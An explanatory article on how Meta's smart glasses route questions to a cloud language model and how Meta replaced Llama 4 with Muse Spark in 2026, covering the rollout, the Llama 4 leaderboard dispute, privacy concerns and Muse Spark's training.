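# Muse Spark replaces Llama 4 on Meta's smart glasses

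## How Meta's smart glasses answer a question, and what Llama 4 did on them

Meta AI is the voice assistant in the smart glasses that Meta sells under the Ray-Ban, Oakley and Meta names. Between May and July 2026, Meta replaced the assistant's language model, Llama 4, with Muse Spark. Llama 4 is a model family from April 2025, and Meta had announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Glasses without a screen got Muse Spark first. Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in one lens, ran a custom version of Llama 4 a little longer.

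Meta AI is the assistant, and the model is the component that composes its answers, so Meta can change the model without renaming the assistant. The assistant has a voice, connects to the wearer's contacts and music, and is available in WhatsApp and Instagram as well as on the glasses. Even specialists confuse the two. *Meta's Muse Spark AI Model Replacing Llama 4 On Its Smart Glasses*, an article on UploadVR, a news site for virtual reality and smart glasses, is correct in its headline, but its first sentence describes Muse Spark as replacing Meta AI.

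A language model takes in text and produces more text, a word or part of a word at a time. What it learned in training is stored in billions of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Llama 4 is an open-weight model, meaning Meta lets people download its weights. Muse Spark is a closed model, meaning Meta keeps the weights and people can use the model only through Meta's own products or an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on its owner's servers. A multimodal model accepts images or sound as well as text, which an assistant with a camera needs. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps with hard questions but takes longer. An agent not only answers questions but also carries out tasks with other software, such as booking a table. A benchmark is a standard test used to compare models.

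### From the wake word to the spoken reply

Suppose a visitor stops in front of a town hall and says, "Hey Meta, what building is this?"

The glasses have been listening for the first two words. The wearer can also set up a long press on the touchpad to do the same thing, according to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025). Spotting one fixed phrase takes so little computation that the glasses can do it themselves. *JOVE ICE* (2026), a general design for AI glasses rather than a description of Meta's, uses a compact neural network to look for a keyword's pattern in the frequencies of the incoming sound. It also handles a short list of commands, including "take photo" and "volume up", without the large model. If the transcript of the wearer's speech contains a listed phrase, the software runs the matching command. Meta's glasses probably do something similar, since some voice controls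 work without Wi-Fi but Meta AI does not, according to Meta's *How to use AI glasses*.

The visitor's question matches no such command, so the glasses have to send it elsewhere for an answer. *Lumos* (Shenoy, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how Meta's engineers divided this work in a research system of the same name. The system comes from Meta Reality Labs, the division behind the glasses, and the glasses on sale may differ from it. In Lumos, three processes run on the device at the same time. Speech recognition starts turning the question into text. The camera takes a picture, and the device shrinks it and begins sending the small copy to the cloud before the speaker has finished. A text reader scans the full-size picture for writing.

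Either the wearer or the software has to decide whether a question needs a picture. For a time the wearer did this by saying "Hey Meta, look and...". Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) record that the company dropped this requirement in November 2024 for English speakers in the United States, Canada and Australia, which left the decision to the software. In one method, described in *JOVE ICE*, a classifier uses the transcript to estimate the probability that the question needs an image, and the glasses take one only if the probability reaches a set threshold. A low threshold wastes battery and bandwidth on needless photos, but a high one can leave the model without an image when the wearer asks about a building. Lumos avoids part of the problem by assuming there is always a picture and reading whatever text is in it. The model in the cloud then determines whether the text matters, because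 a component on the device that understood the question would be slow and not very good.

The glasses have no mobile connection of their own. They send the data over Bluetooth to the paired phone, which connects to the internet through Wi-Fi or its cellular plan, as Built In's *Meta Glasses* explains. The phone then sends the data to Meta's servers. Meta tells wearers that when they ask about their surroundings, a photo is sent to its cloud. But ordinary photos stay on the glasses until the owner imports them to a phone, Meta (2026) writes in a set of answers about privacy. By default, Meta keeps voice recordings and transcripts for up to a year, and trained reviewers may hear some of the recordings, though the wearer can delete them sooner.

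In the Lumos design, the model on the server receives the small picture, the words the device recognized and their positions, and the text of the question. If a name is written over the town hall's door, the model receives it as text and does not have to read it from a blurry thumbnail. The model writes an answer, a second program on the server turns it into speech, and the speakers in the frame play it. The visitor can later find the question, photo and reply in the Meta AI app.

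Most of the clever design in Lumos is aimed at reducing the wait for an answer. A full-size picture of 3,000 by 4,000 pixels takes several seconds to upload, and a model in the cloud can't start until it arrives. Lumos instead sends a small copy of 450 by 600 pixels, about one forty-fourth as many, which arrives within a few hundred milliseconds. But writing in the small copy is often illegible, even to a person. Given only that copy, the model correctly answered 52% of questions about text in the scene. When Shenoy and colleagues added the text that the device had read from the full-size picture, it answered 80% correctly. Reading the text took 0.9 seconds but usually didn't lengthen the wait, because it ran while the small copy was uploading. The whole exchange took up to five seconds on average.

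A five-second delay matters little in a chat window, where the answer appears word by word and the reader can skim ahead or do something else. On glasses without a screen, the wearer waits in silence and then hears a reply that can't be skimmed. Meta therefore tunes the assistant on its glasses for short replies, which UploadVR explains as a way to avoid occupying the wearer's hearing for too long. Reasoning models are also an awkward fit, because each intermediate step adds to the wait. Skipping the transcript can save time. *VisionClaw* (2026), a research system that runs on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, sends audio directly to a Google model that understands speech, along with about one compressed video frame per second. This also preserves tone of voice, which a transcript loses.

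### Who chooses the model

Because the model runs on a server, Meta can replace it without replacing the glasses. Meta's release notes for June 2026 listed Muse Spark among the improvements to glasses that people already owned, along with a battery saver mode and support for Japanese.

Meta decides which model answers "Hey Meta" at any given time, and the wearer cannot change it. Meta's instructions for the assistant explain how to wake it and what to ask, but include no setting for picking a model or keeping the old one. The wearer also cannot have Meta AI pass a question to a competitor. UploadVR, in its *Meta Ray-Ban Display Review*, wished for a command like "Hey Meta, ask ChatGPT" and noted that Meta did not support one. Separate software can get around this, as *VisionClaw* does by sending the camera and microphone feeds to Google's Gemini. Llama 4's weights are open, so anyone with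 suitable hardware can also keep running it, though not through "Hey Meta".

### The glasses

By Meta's count, millions of people use the glasses every day, many of them as much for music, photos and calls as for questions. Most models have a camera, microphones and speakers but no screen. Ray-Ban Meta is the oldest line. Oakley Meta comes in two versions, HSTN for general wear and Vanguard for sport. Runners who pair Vanguard with a Garmin device can give some commands with a single word, without saying "Hey Meta". The June 2026 release notes also list a third line, Meta Glasses.

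Unlike the ordinary Ray-Ban Meta, the Meta Ray-Ban Display has a screen, so Meta AI can answer with text and pictures as well as speech. A question about the weather, for example, brings up a five-day forecast. The screen sits in front of the right eye only and shows an image of 600 by 600 pixels. Meta began selling the glasses in the United States on 30 September 2025 for $799, including a wristband that reads the electrical signals of the wrist muscles so that the wearer can click by pinching their fingers (Meta, 2025). The glasses weigh 69 grams, compared with 52 for the ordinary Ray-Ban Meta, and also depend on the phone for their connection.

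### Llama 4 and the dispute over its scores

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, while a third was still in training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives their sizes in parameters, also called weights.

| Version | Total parameters | Active for each token | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16 | Released April 2025 |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 128 | Released April 2025 |
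| Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | 16 | Previewed, never released |

The gap between the two parameter columns comes from a design called mixture of experts. A conventional model uses all its parameters on every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Llama 4 instead has layers split into parallel blocks, called experts, and uses only some of them at a time. In Maverick's expert layers, each token goes to one expert that all tokens share and to one of 128 others. The server must hold all 400 billion parameters in memory but computes with only about 4% of them for each token. This makes answers cheaper and faster to produce, which is a sensible trade for glasses that talk.

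Meta also trained Llama 4 on text, images and video stills in a single network, whereas many earlier systems had added a vision component to a finished text model. Llama 4 could therefore take a photo and a question together. It produced text or code in 12 supported languages, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the family, so other software spoke the answer aloud on the glasses. Meta called the Maverick version its workhorse for assistants and chat, and later compared Muse Spark with that version.

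Meta trained Maverick partly on the outputs of Behemoth, a larger model, using a technique called distillation. Maverick learned from the probabilities Behemoth gave to possible next words, as well as from the actual next words in the training text. Meta wrote in April 2025 that Behemoth, though unfinished, already beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta never released Behemoth. In *Llama 4*, a page of notes on a personal website, Lockwood attributes this to poor performance, which is plausible, but the page is weak evidence for it.

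The released models ran into trouble within days over Maverick's ranking on the LMArena leaderboard. Visitors to LMArena put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Meta's announcement gave Maverick a rating of 1417, which put it second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But according to the small print, the rating belonged to "an experimental chat version", and people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. The developer Simon Willison told The Verge, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the ranking had greatly impressed him before he noticed the small print.

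LMArena objected in a statement preserved by Willison (2025), writing that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters. The site also publicly released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests and changed its rules. In Meta's defence, the old rules did not forbid custom versions, and the model had "Experimental" in its name on the site, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. But voters could not tell from this that the free download would score differently.

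The downloadable Maverick did score differently, ranking 32nd on 12 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The fall from 2nd was smaller than it looks, because the ratings in between were close together and the same table ranked some older models above widely used ones from Anthropic. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) made a broader criticism after searching the site's data for models that companies were testing under code names. It counted 27 from Meta on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the one for images. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result will tend to get an inflated score, even if only through luck.

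Meta faced a more serious accusation at the same time, that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test questions so that the model could score well from memory. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* traced the accusation to online rumours. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied it, writing that "we would never do that". He said the uneven quality users were reporting arose because the companies hosting the model still needed to adjust their software.

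Nine months later, in January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, revived the argument. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview. This supports the complaint about the leaderboard and extends it to other tests, but it does not support the claim about test sets, which is a different kind of cheating. LeCun's evidence is also limited because, by his own account, he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving for a company built on a rival approach. He is a more reliable source on the consequences. He said Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. In 2025 Zuckerberg set up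 Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that built Muse Spark.

Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model on an index that combines results from many benchmarks and, unlike the leaderboard, does not depend on visitors' votes. Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at its release, which is respectable for a free download but well short of what Meta's announcement suggested. Newer models have since overtaken it, and the same page now ranks it 160th of 248.

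### Llama 4 on the glasses

Meta never announced when Llama 4 reached the glasses. In its April 2025 launch post, Meta invited people to try Meta AI with the new model in WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram Direct and on the web, but did not list the glasses. The release notes for the glasses go back to January 2024 and include changes as small as a new voice, but they do not name Llama 4. The information that the glasses were using Llama 4 by 2026 comes from UploadVR's reporting on its replacement.

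The notes do list new abilities for the assistant during Llama 4's time. From May 2025, people in the European Union could ask about what they saw. That month Meta also began a wider release of Live AI in the United States and Canada. In this mode, the assistant watches a continuous stream from the camera, and the wearer doesn't have to repeat "Hey Meta". Meta added longer descriptions for blind and low-vision users in June and calendar events in August. These additions reveal little about the model, since a new feature can come from other software or from Meta's decision to open an existing one to another country.

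Live AI then failed in front of a large audience at Connect, Meta's yearly conference, on 17 September 2025. The assistant complimented the chef Jack Mancuso on his soy sauce and other ingredients. When he asked what to do first to make a Korean-inspired steak sauce, it repeatedly told him that he had already combined the base ingredients, which he had not. Later in the show, Zuckerberg, wearing Meta Ray-Ban Display, tried four times to accept a video call and could not. On stage, he blamed the Wi-Fi, Lutz (2025) reported for Fortune in *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo*.

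Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, gave a different explanation shortly afterwards, which UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* recounts. When Mancuso said "Hey Meta, start Live AI", the venue's loudspeakers carried his voice and started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had routed all Live AI traffic on the campus to a development server to protect the demonstration, and the requests from all those glasses overwhelmed the server. A separate bug caused the failed call. The screen had gone to sleep just as the call arrived, and the timing of the two events triggered the bug, which blocked that call and the ones after it.

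Bosworth fully explained what happened with the video call, but his explanation of the sauce demonstration is incomplete. An overloaded server explains silence or delay better than it explains a fluent wrong answer, repeated. UploadVR guessed that the failing server had replayed stored replies from a rehearsal, or that Meta had partly staged the demonstration. Either way, the episode is poor evidence about Llama 4, since too much traffic can bring down a server whatever model it runs, and the video call did not depend on a language model. UploadVR's writer had also tried Live AI in the United States and found that it worked as Meta described.

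UploadVR's reviewer wore Meta Ray-Ban Display almost every day for about a month that autumn. He liked the finger gesture that summons Meta AI and used the assistant far more often because of it. But he judged it less advanced than OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, the competing models current at the time. It sometimes failed when a question required it to infer something from context, and because it was not a reasoning model, it could not work through a complicated request before responding. Sometimes he got a wrong answer from the glasses and took out his phone to ask another assistant, which the glasses are supposed to make unnecessary.

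When UploadVR reported the switch to Muse Spark in 2026, it said this review had described how Llama 4 "felt like an anchor on the AI features of the glasses". The review does not use the word "anchor" or name Llama 4, but the summary fairly represents its complaint. The review describes one person's experience and does not count right and wrong answers.

Some of the reviewer's other frustrations had nothing to do with the model. Past messages took more than ten seconds to load, shared photos and videos sometimes took more than a minute, and video calls stuttered even with strong connections at both ends. He blamed the Bluetooth link to the phone, which a new model on Meta's servers would not change.

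## The switch from Llama 4 to Muse Spark, May to July 2026

When Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April, it said the model would reach the glasses "in the coming weeks", along with WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). The model already powered the Meta AI app and website. Meta stressed the model's ability to understand images, giving the example of a photo of an airport snack shelf from which Meta AI could pick out the snacks with the most protein. It also wrote that the assistant on the glasses would better understand the wearer's surroundings.

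Vision was a reasonable thing to fix first. In the week of the announcement, a Gizmodo reviewer who had used the Ray-Ban Meta glasses at length called their ability to identify things "very hit or miss" and wrote that it failed about as often as it worked.

### The rollout

Wearers then waited almost five weeks for the rollout to begin. The April software updates added photo editing tools to Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta, and Audible's audiobooks to Meta Ray-Ban Display, but Muse Spark does not appear in Meta's release notes for that month. On 12 May, Meta updated its April announcement to say that Muse Spark was starting to reach Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta in the United States and Canada, gradually, "over the next few weeks". Meta Ray-Ban Display would get it "this summer".

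| Date in 2026 | Glasses | Countries | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Meta's AI glasses in general | None named | Meta promises Muse Spark "in the coming weeks" |
| 12 May | Ray-Ban Meta, Oakley Meta | US, Canada | Gradual rollout starts |
| 23 June | Meta Glasses | On sale in 17 countries | New line launches with Muse Spark |
| Week of 29 June | Ray-Ban Meta, Oakley Meta, Meta Glasses | None named | Muse Spark appears in the release notes for version 26 |
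| Week of 27 July | Meta Ray-Ban Display | US | Gradual rollout starts |

Many people already owned glasses that were due to receive Muse Spark. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, sold more than 7 million Ray-Ban and Oakley pairs in 2025 alone, according to virtual.reality.news, which cites TechTimes. In May, Android Central's *Meta's Muse Spark arrives on AI Glasses Gen 1* (2026) reported that the rollout included the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta, then almost three years old, although its writer could not yet find anyone who had received the model. One person in a Reddit thread had received an update, but it seemed unrelated.

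On 23 June Meta launched Meta Glasses, its first line without the Ray-Ban or Oakley name. Two of the three styles, Adventurer and Fury, start at $299, about $80 less than the comparable Ray-Ban pair. The third, designed with Kylie Jenner, starts at $399 and can speak in an imitation of her voice. Meta wrote in the launch post that Meta Glasses were the first to have Muse Spark "from Day 1" and that the model was "also now available" on Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta in the United States and Canada.

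The new hardware contributed little to the change. Sutrich (2026), in *Why Meta's new smart AI glasses might not be for everyone*, found no difference in features between Meta Glasses and Meta's 2025 models, apart from extras such as the Jenner voice. The new line has a slightly better chip, and some conversations with Meta AI ran marginally faster on it, but he doubted that anyone would notice without timing the responses.

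Meta's release notes first list Muse Spark in version 26, for the week of 29 June, seven weeks after the rollout began. Version 25 came out two days after the 12 May announcement, but its notes omit Muse Spark. The delay is probably because release notes accompany new software for the glasses and the phone app, whereas Meta can change a model on its servers at any time. Many wearers in North America probably had Muse Spark well before the notes listed it.

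Press reports date the switch to May or June, depending on which step the writer counted as the start. Android Central used the 12 May announcement. UploadVR's *Meta's Muse Spark AI Model Replaces LLama 4 On Its Smart Glasses* also gives May, though it was published in June because its author was catching up on several months of news. It states that the model replaced Llama 4 on all Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses except Meta Ray-Ban Display. This is a broader claim than Meta made, since Meta had named only two countries.

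Meta Glasses were the first glasses to go on sale with Muse Spark, but older pairs had already been getting it for up to six weeks. Other outlets treated the new frames as the model's first hardware, including Dotson (2026) in *Meta ships first smart glasses powered by its Superintelligence Labs' Muse Spark*, published on 23 June, and Wareable in *Meta uses its own $299 frames to debut the Muse Spark*. Meta built the model for all its products and put it in the phone app first, although Wareable describes it as designed for wearable devices.

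Meta did not announce when the model would reach existing glasses outside the United States and Canada. The version 26 notes name no countries for Muse Spark, although they list 21 for another feature. The model may have become available everywhere, or Meta may have left out the restriction. The launch post for Meta Glasses is also unclear. Meta sold them in 17 countries, mostly in Europe, and applied the words "in the US and Canada" only to the older lines. Taken literally, this means that a new $299 pair in Germany had Muse Spark in June, while a Ray-Ban Meta sold there might not have. Meta may have worded the sentence loosely.

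### Why Meta Ray-Ban Display came last

For almost five weeks after Meta Glasses launched, Meta's cheapest new glasses ran the company's newest model while the $799 Meta Ray-Ban Display still ran a custom version of Llama 4. Display owners got the new model about eleven weeks after it first reached owners of the other glasses on 12 May.

In June, UploadVR wrote that moving the Display's visual answers to the new model was "likely" taking the extra time. This was the site's inference rather than information from Meta. On glasses without a screen, Meta AI only produces words for a synthetic voice to read out. On the Display, it also creates a visual answer to many questions, often with images from the web.

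Switching to Muse Spark could plausibly have broken the layout of visual answers on the Display. When a wearer asks about the weather, other software has to turn the model's reply into a forecast that fits the small screen, and that software expects the reply in a particular form. A new model might answer well but format its output differently. Meta also had a reason to be careful with visual answers because they led to more engagement from wearers, according to its post marking six months of the Display.

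In the same post, Meta announced that Muse Spark would arrive in the summer. It did not explain the wait then, in the 12 May update, or when the model arrived. The Display has different software versions and release dates from the other glasses, so Meta may simply have scheduled the work for later.

Android Authority's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses are getting smarter* (2026) reported on 29 July that the update had begun rolling out that week to owners in the United States, again gradually. Meta suggested asking the glasses "is this a good source of fiber?" while holding some food, or having them find a coffee shop with good wifi.

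### What the model changed and what arrived alongside it

Meta said Muse Spark would help the glasses' assistant give smarter answers on subjects from sports scores to local restaurants, better understand what the wearer was looking at, and help more with daily life, such as keeping up healthy habits or a calendar. The first two improvements depend heavily on the model. The third also depends on connections to other services, some of which predated the switch. Wearers in the United States and Canada, for example, had been able to connect a Google or Outlook calendar since August 2025.

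Meta did not claim that replies on the glasses would be faster. In April it promised "a smarter and faster Meta AI" in general, and in May it announced faster voice responses in the phone app. In its June and July posts about the glasses, it mentioned smarter answers and clearer vision but not speed. UploadVR expected Muse Spark's small size to help on glasses, where slow answers are especially annoying. That is reasonable, but the model is only one of several causes of delay. The photo also has to travel from the glasses to the phone and then to Meta's servers.

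It is also unclear how much the model reasons before it answers on the glasses. In the app, people can choose between an Instant mode and a Thinking mode, which spends longer on hard questions. Meta wrote in April that it would bring these modes to the glasses, but its later posts about Muse Spark on the glasses do not mention them. UploadVR complained in 2025 that, among other things, the Display's model could not work through a complicated request. If Muse Spark always answers instantly on the glasses, it might fix less of that problem than its results in the app suggest.

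Some abilities that Meta associated with Muse Spark were on the glasses before the model was. In May, Meta credited Muse Spark with letting people interrupt the assistant and change the subject while talking to it in the app. But Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta HSTN glasses had let users in the United States and Canada interrupt the assistant and ask follow-up questions since March. Live AI was also on the glasses before it came to the app in May.

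The version 26 notes list Muse Spark with twelve other changes. With one, the glasses take several frames with each photo so that the wearer can keep the best. Another lets people mute or end a call by voice. Live translation gained 14 languages, for a total of 20, though people in Meta's early access program had been trying some of the new ones since March. Meta does not connect any of these changes to the new model.

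Conversation focus, which amplifies the voice of the person in front of the wearer in a noisy room, predates the switch. Early access members in the United States and Canada had it in February, when the glasses still used Llama 4. It is the feature easiest to mistake for an effect of the switch, because Meta describes it as a use of AI. By July, it was also the only feature of the glasses whose use Meta had limited. Engadget's *Meta Glasses review* (2026) reports that using it for more than three hours a month requires a $20 monthly subscription. Muse Spark required no subscription.

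Recall email, which reads out messages on request, is less clearly tied to Muse Spark. It arrived in the week of 14 May, in English, in the same two countries where Muse Spark had just begun to appear. Meta does not name the model behind the feature in its release notes. Muse Spark may have made it practical, but Llama 4 could presumably read an email aloud too.

In July, the Display received other features along with the new model. Owners could now browse Threads, Meta's text-based social network, and had a new way to share photos to Instagram. Members of the early access program could write a question to Meta AI by moving a finger on any surface, which the wristband detected. This makes the assistant usable in a quiet room, whichever model it runs on.

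### Did the answers get better?

The evidence that answers improved comes mostly from reviewers' impressions. A series of articles by James Pero, who reviews smart glasses for Gizmodo, comes closest to a comparison over time.

On 11 June, Pero (2026), in *Meta's Smart Glasses Are Long Ways From Their 'Eureka' Moment*, counted the AI among the less useful parts of Meta's AI glasses. He had found few practical uses for the camera's recognition beyond translating menus and describing things nearby, and he called Meta AI's tendency to get things wrong "a real issue" in his experience. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told him that the product's two biggest hurdles were the quality of Meta AI and the slow arrival of other companies' apps. Neither man named the model, and Meta had by then been replacing Llama 4 with Muse Spark for a month, so the criticism may concern either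 model or both.

Eighteen days later, Pero (2026) reviewed the $299 Fury in *Meta Fury AI Glasses Review* and listed "Muse Spark is smarter than Meta AI" among its advantages. He presumably meant that the assistant had become smarter than it was with its old model. He also wrote that recent software upgrades made "a notable difference". Pero had been hard on the assistant before, so this clear change of tone counts for more than praise from a reviewer who had always liked it.

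In October, however, Pero (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) Review*, listed "Still quirks with Muse" as a drawback of the next Ray-Ban generation and found its AI features unchanged. By then, "Muse" could also refer to the Muse agent, the app Meta had launched in September.

On 20 July, Engadget's reviewer wrote that the update had "generally led to a smoother and more capable assistant", but gave no examples of questions the assistant now got right. Owners of the glasses had often told the reviewer that they hardly used the AI features, and the reviewer found that Live AI could still feel more like a novelty than something most people need.

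A less favourable test by Popular Mechanics in July found that Muse Spark's responses were still inconsistent, according to virtual.reality.news. The site summarises the test in one sentence and does not include the questions, but the finding is consistent with Pero's remark about quirks.

In *I tested AI glasses in Paris. Here's what they got wrong*, a travel writer standing under the Eiffel Tower asked a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses how tall it was. The glasses answered 330 metres, but when the writer asked again a few minutes later, they answered 324 metres with the same confidence. The second figure is the tower's height before engineers added a new antenna in 2022, so the assistant seems to have alternated between current and outdated information. The error is harmless, but a wearer who asked only once would have had no way to notice it. The article doesn't establish which model answered,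 so the episode isn't evidence for or against Muse Spark.

Some praise for Muse Spark may actually be about Llama 4. In Tom's Guide's *I stopped weighing my food*, a marathon runner describes using the Display to estimate the calories in meals. The article credits an April update that brought Muse Spark to the glasses, but Meta did not start putting the model on the Display until late July. If the runner used the feature in the spring, the estimates came from Llama 4.

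This confusion is hard to avoid, because wearers cannot switch between the two models to compare them. With a gradual rollout, they may not know which one they have. Reviewers also knew that Meta had promised smarter answers, and people who expect an improvement are more likely to notice one.

A fair test would put the same questions and photos to both models and count the correct answers. It would need many questions, because a weekend of casual use can reveal only a dramatic improvement. If both models are equally good and average half the answers right, and a reviewer asks each of them 20 questions, the new model will still come out ahead by three or more about one time in five by chance.

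Even a good result would not necessarily show that the model was responsible. Meta made its Lumos research system much more accurate on text in a scene by improving how it read the picture, without changing the language model. Meta could also have improved the glasses' camera software or the way they send photos when it introduced Muse Spark, and wearers would have noticed only that the assistant seemed smarter.

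The quality of the answers matters most to people who cannot check them. A blind person may act on a misread menu price that a sighted person would often notice. Pero thought camera recognition could be very useful to people with impaired vision, though he saw little in it for everyone else. He was guessing at other people's needs, not reporting a blind wearer's experience.

Meta offered features for blind and low-vision wearers before the switch. In February 2026 it extended its more detailed descriptions to Live AI, and in April it brought Be My Eyes to the Display. Be My Eyes connects the wearer with a sighted volunteer who describes what the camera shows, so replacing Llama 4 did not affect it.

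### Photos, recordings and the privacy dispute

Muse Spark processes questions from the glasses on Meta's servers, as Llama 4 did, so questions and photos take the same route as before.

Meta's policy of keeping voice recordings and transcripts for up to a year by default predates the switch. Its announcements of Muse Spark on the glasses do not mention new terms for photos or recordings. A better model could still increase the amount of data Meta receives, because people who get useful answers ask more questions.

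Meta's use of photos that wearers take for the assistant was already disputed. According to Pero's June review, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported earlier in 2026 that Meta was training its AI on pictures and videos from "Hey Meta" requests. Human reviewers looked at some of this material, which included people having sex or using the bathroom, as well as banking information.

Unlike ordinary pictures, photos that accompany a question to Meta AI may be seen by a reviewer. Wearers may not think of this when they ask a question, especially now that the software can determine automatically that a question needs a picture.

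In Pero's unsympathetic summary, Meta responded that people should read its terms of service more carefully. He wrote on 29 June, nearly seven weeks after the rollout began, that the company had not changed its policies since the report. This is some evidence that the switch did not change the data terms, though it comes from a critic's review and not from a comparison of the terms.

People near the wearer have a different complaint, since they never agreed to any terms. A light on the frame comes on during recording, and the camera already would not work if someone covered the light. Some owners drilled out the light to get around this. In July, Meta announced an update that shuts off the camera if the glasses detect that the light has been tampered with or destroyed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in Fortune, describes this as an update for second-generation glasses, whereas Engadget and Sutrich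 write that it covers all of the glasses. Engadget calls the update mandatory.

The update addresses little besides deliberate secret recording. The light does not warn people who do not know what it means, and Pero pointed out that the Fury's smaller camera is harder to spot. Sutrich preferred the approach of Solos, a competitor that offers a physical camera cover that bystanders can see.

Facial recognition would make the glasses a greater privacy risk, because wearers could use it to identify strangers. According to Pero, The New York Times reported in February that people inside Meta were interested in launching it, and Wired found dormant code for it in the Meta AI app in June. Meta removed the code after a public outcry, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Pero wrote at the end of June that Meta had still not officially ruled the feature out.

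Meta answers the wider criticism by saying that the glasses have clear settings and built-in safeguards, and that people will work out the rest. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, met the press around the launch of Meta Glasses, and *Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems* (Pero, 2026) reports his suggestion that public opinion will decide what privacy people can expect around smart glasses. This is plausible to a degree, since people did get used to phones with cameras, but it puts the burden on bystanders while the norms are forming. Engadget noted in July that some places, including courtrooms, were already beginning to ban the glasses.

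## How Muse Spark was built and how it scored

Benchmarks, unlike trials of the glasses, test the model by itself and allow a comparison with Llama 4 and competitors. However, the test conditions are very different from those on the glasses, and Meta ran some of the tests itself.

### The new laboratory

Meta formed Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in response to the disappointment over Llama 4. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. The stake has no voting rights. As part of the deal, Scale's cofounder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as its first chief AI officer and the head of MSL. He and Mark Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from competing laboratories. Some pay packages reportedly reached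 hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares.

Meta says the new unit spent nine months rebuilding its AI methods and software "from the ground up", faster than in any earlier development cycle. Counting back from the Muse Spark announcement puts the start of that work in July 2025, within weeks of the Scale AI deal.

In March 2026, shortly before the model came out, Meta created another AI organization under Maher Saba, who had worked in Reality Labs and reports to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Saba's group builds what an internal memo called a "data engine" for improving the models. Kahn writes that many observers saw this as a hedge, with Saba's group handling products while Wang pursued longer-term goals.

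Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model. Meta kept it small so it could test its new methods before spending more on larger models.

### How Meta trained the model

Meta's technical post of 8 April describes three stages at which more computation makes the model more capable: pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering questions.

Muse Spark acquired its basic grasp of text and images in pretraining, where a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of material. Meta changed the architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts), the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the selection of training data. It says these changes together cut training compute more than tenfold, but it doesn't describe any of them in detail. More than 1,000 physicians helped Meta choose the training data for health questions.

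In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, receives a grade for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Meta tracked the model's progress with two measures. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves on a single attempt, and pass@16 is the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. A model with a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@16 is almost 100%, because it fails all 16 attempts on only about one problem in 65,000.

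Meta tracked both pass@1 and pass@16 because reinforcement learning can make a model's answers less varied. If one reliable method keeps earning rewards, the model may stop trying unusual ones. Pass@1 then rises, but pass@16 stays flat or falls because the model can no longer find solutions to the hardest problems by chance. Meta reports that both measures rose for Muse Spark and concludes that the model became more reliable without losing variety.

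The growth was log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the training steps added about the same number of points. Meta emphasizes that this makes progress predictable, but it also means that each equal gain takes more and more training. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds three points, the next three points take another 2,000 steps and the three after that take 4,000. Meta measured pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems, where memorizing can help. Accuracy also rose smoothly on problems the model had not seen in training, which is better evidence of real improvement, although Meta chose which results to show.

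Reasoning models often learn to write very long chains of intermediate steps, because extra steps tend to help and carry no penalty in training. Meta subtracted a penalty for thinking time from the reward for a correct answer. In an invented example, a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.02 points for every 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A method that uses 20,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average. A method that uses 5,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Training favours the shorter method even though it is wrong twice as often. The size of the penalty therefore matters a great deal, but Meta does not give it.

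On tests such as the mathematics competition AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then led it to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls "thought compression". After that, its solutions grew longer again and its results improved further. Meta describes this pattern only for a subset of its evaluations, and competition mathematics is very different from answering questions about a photo.

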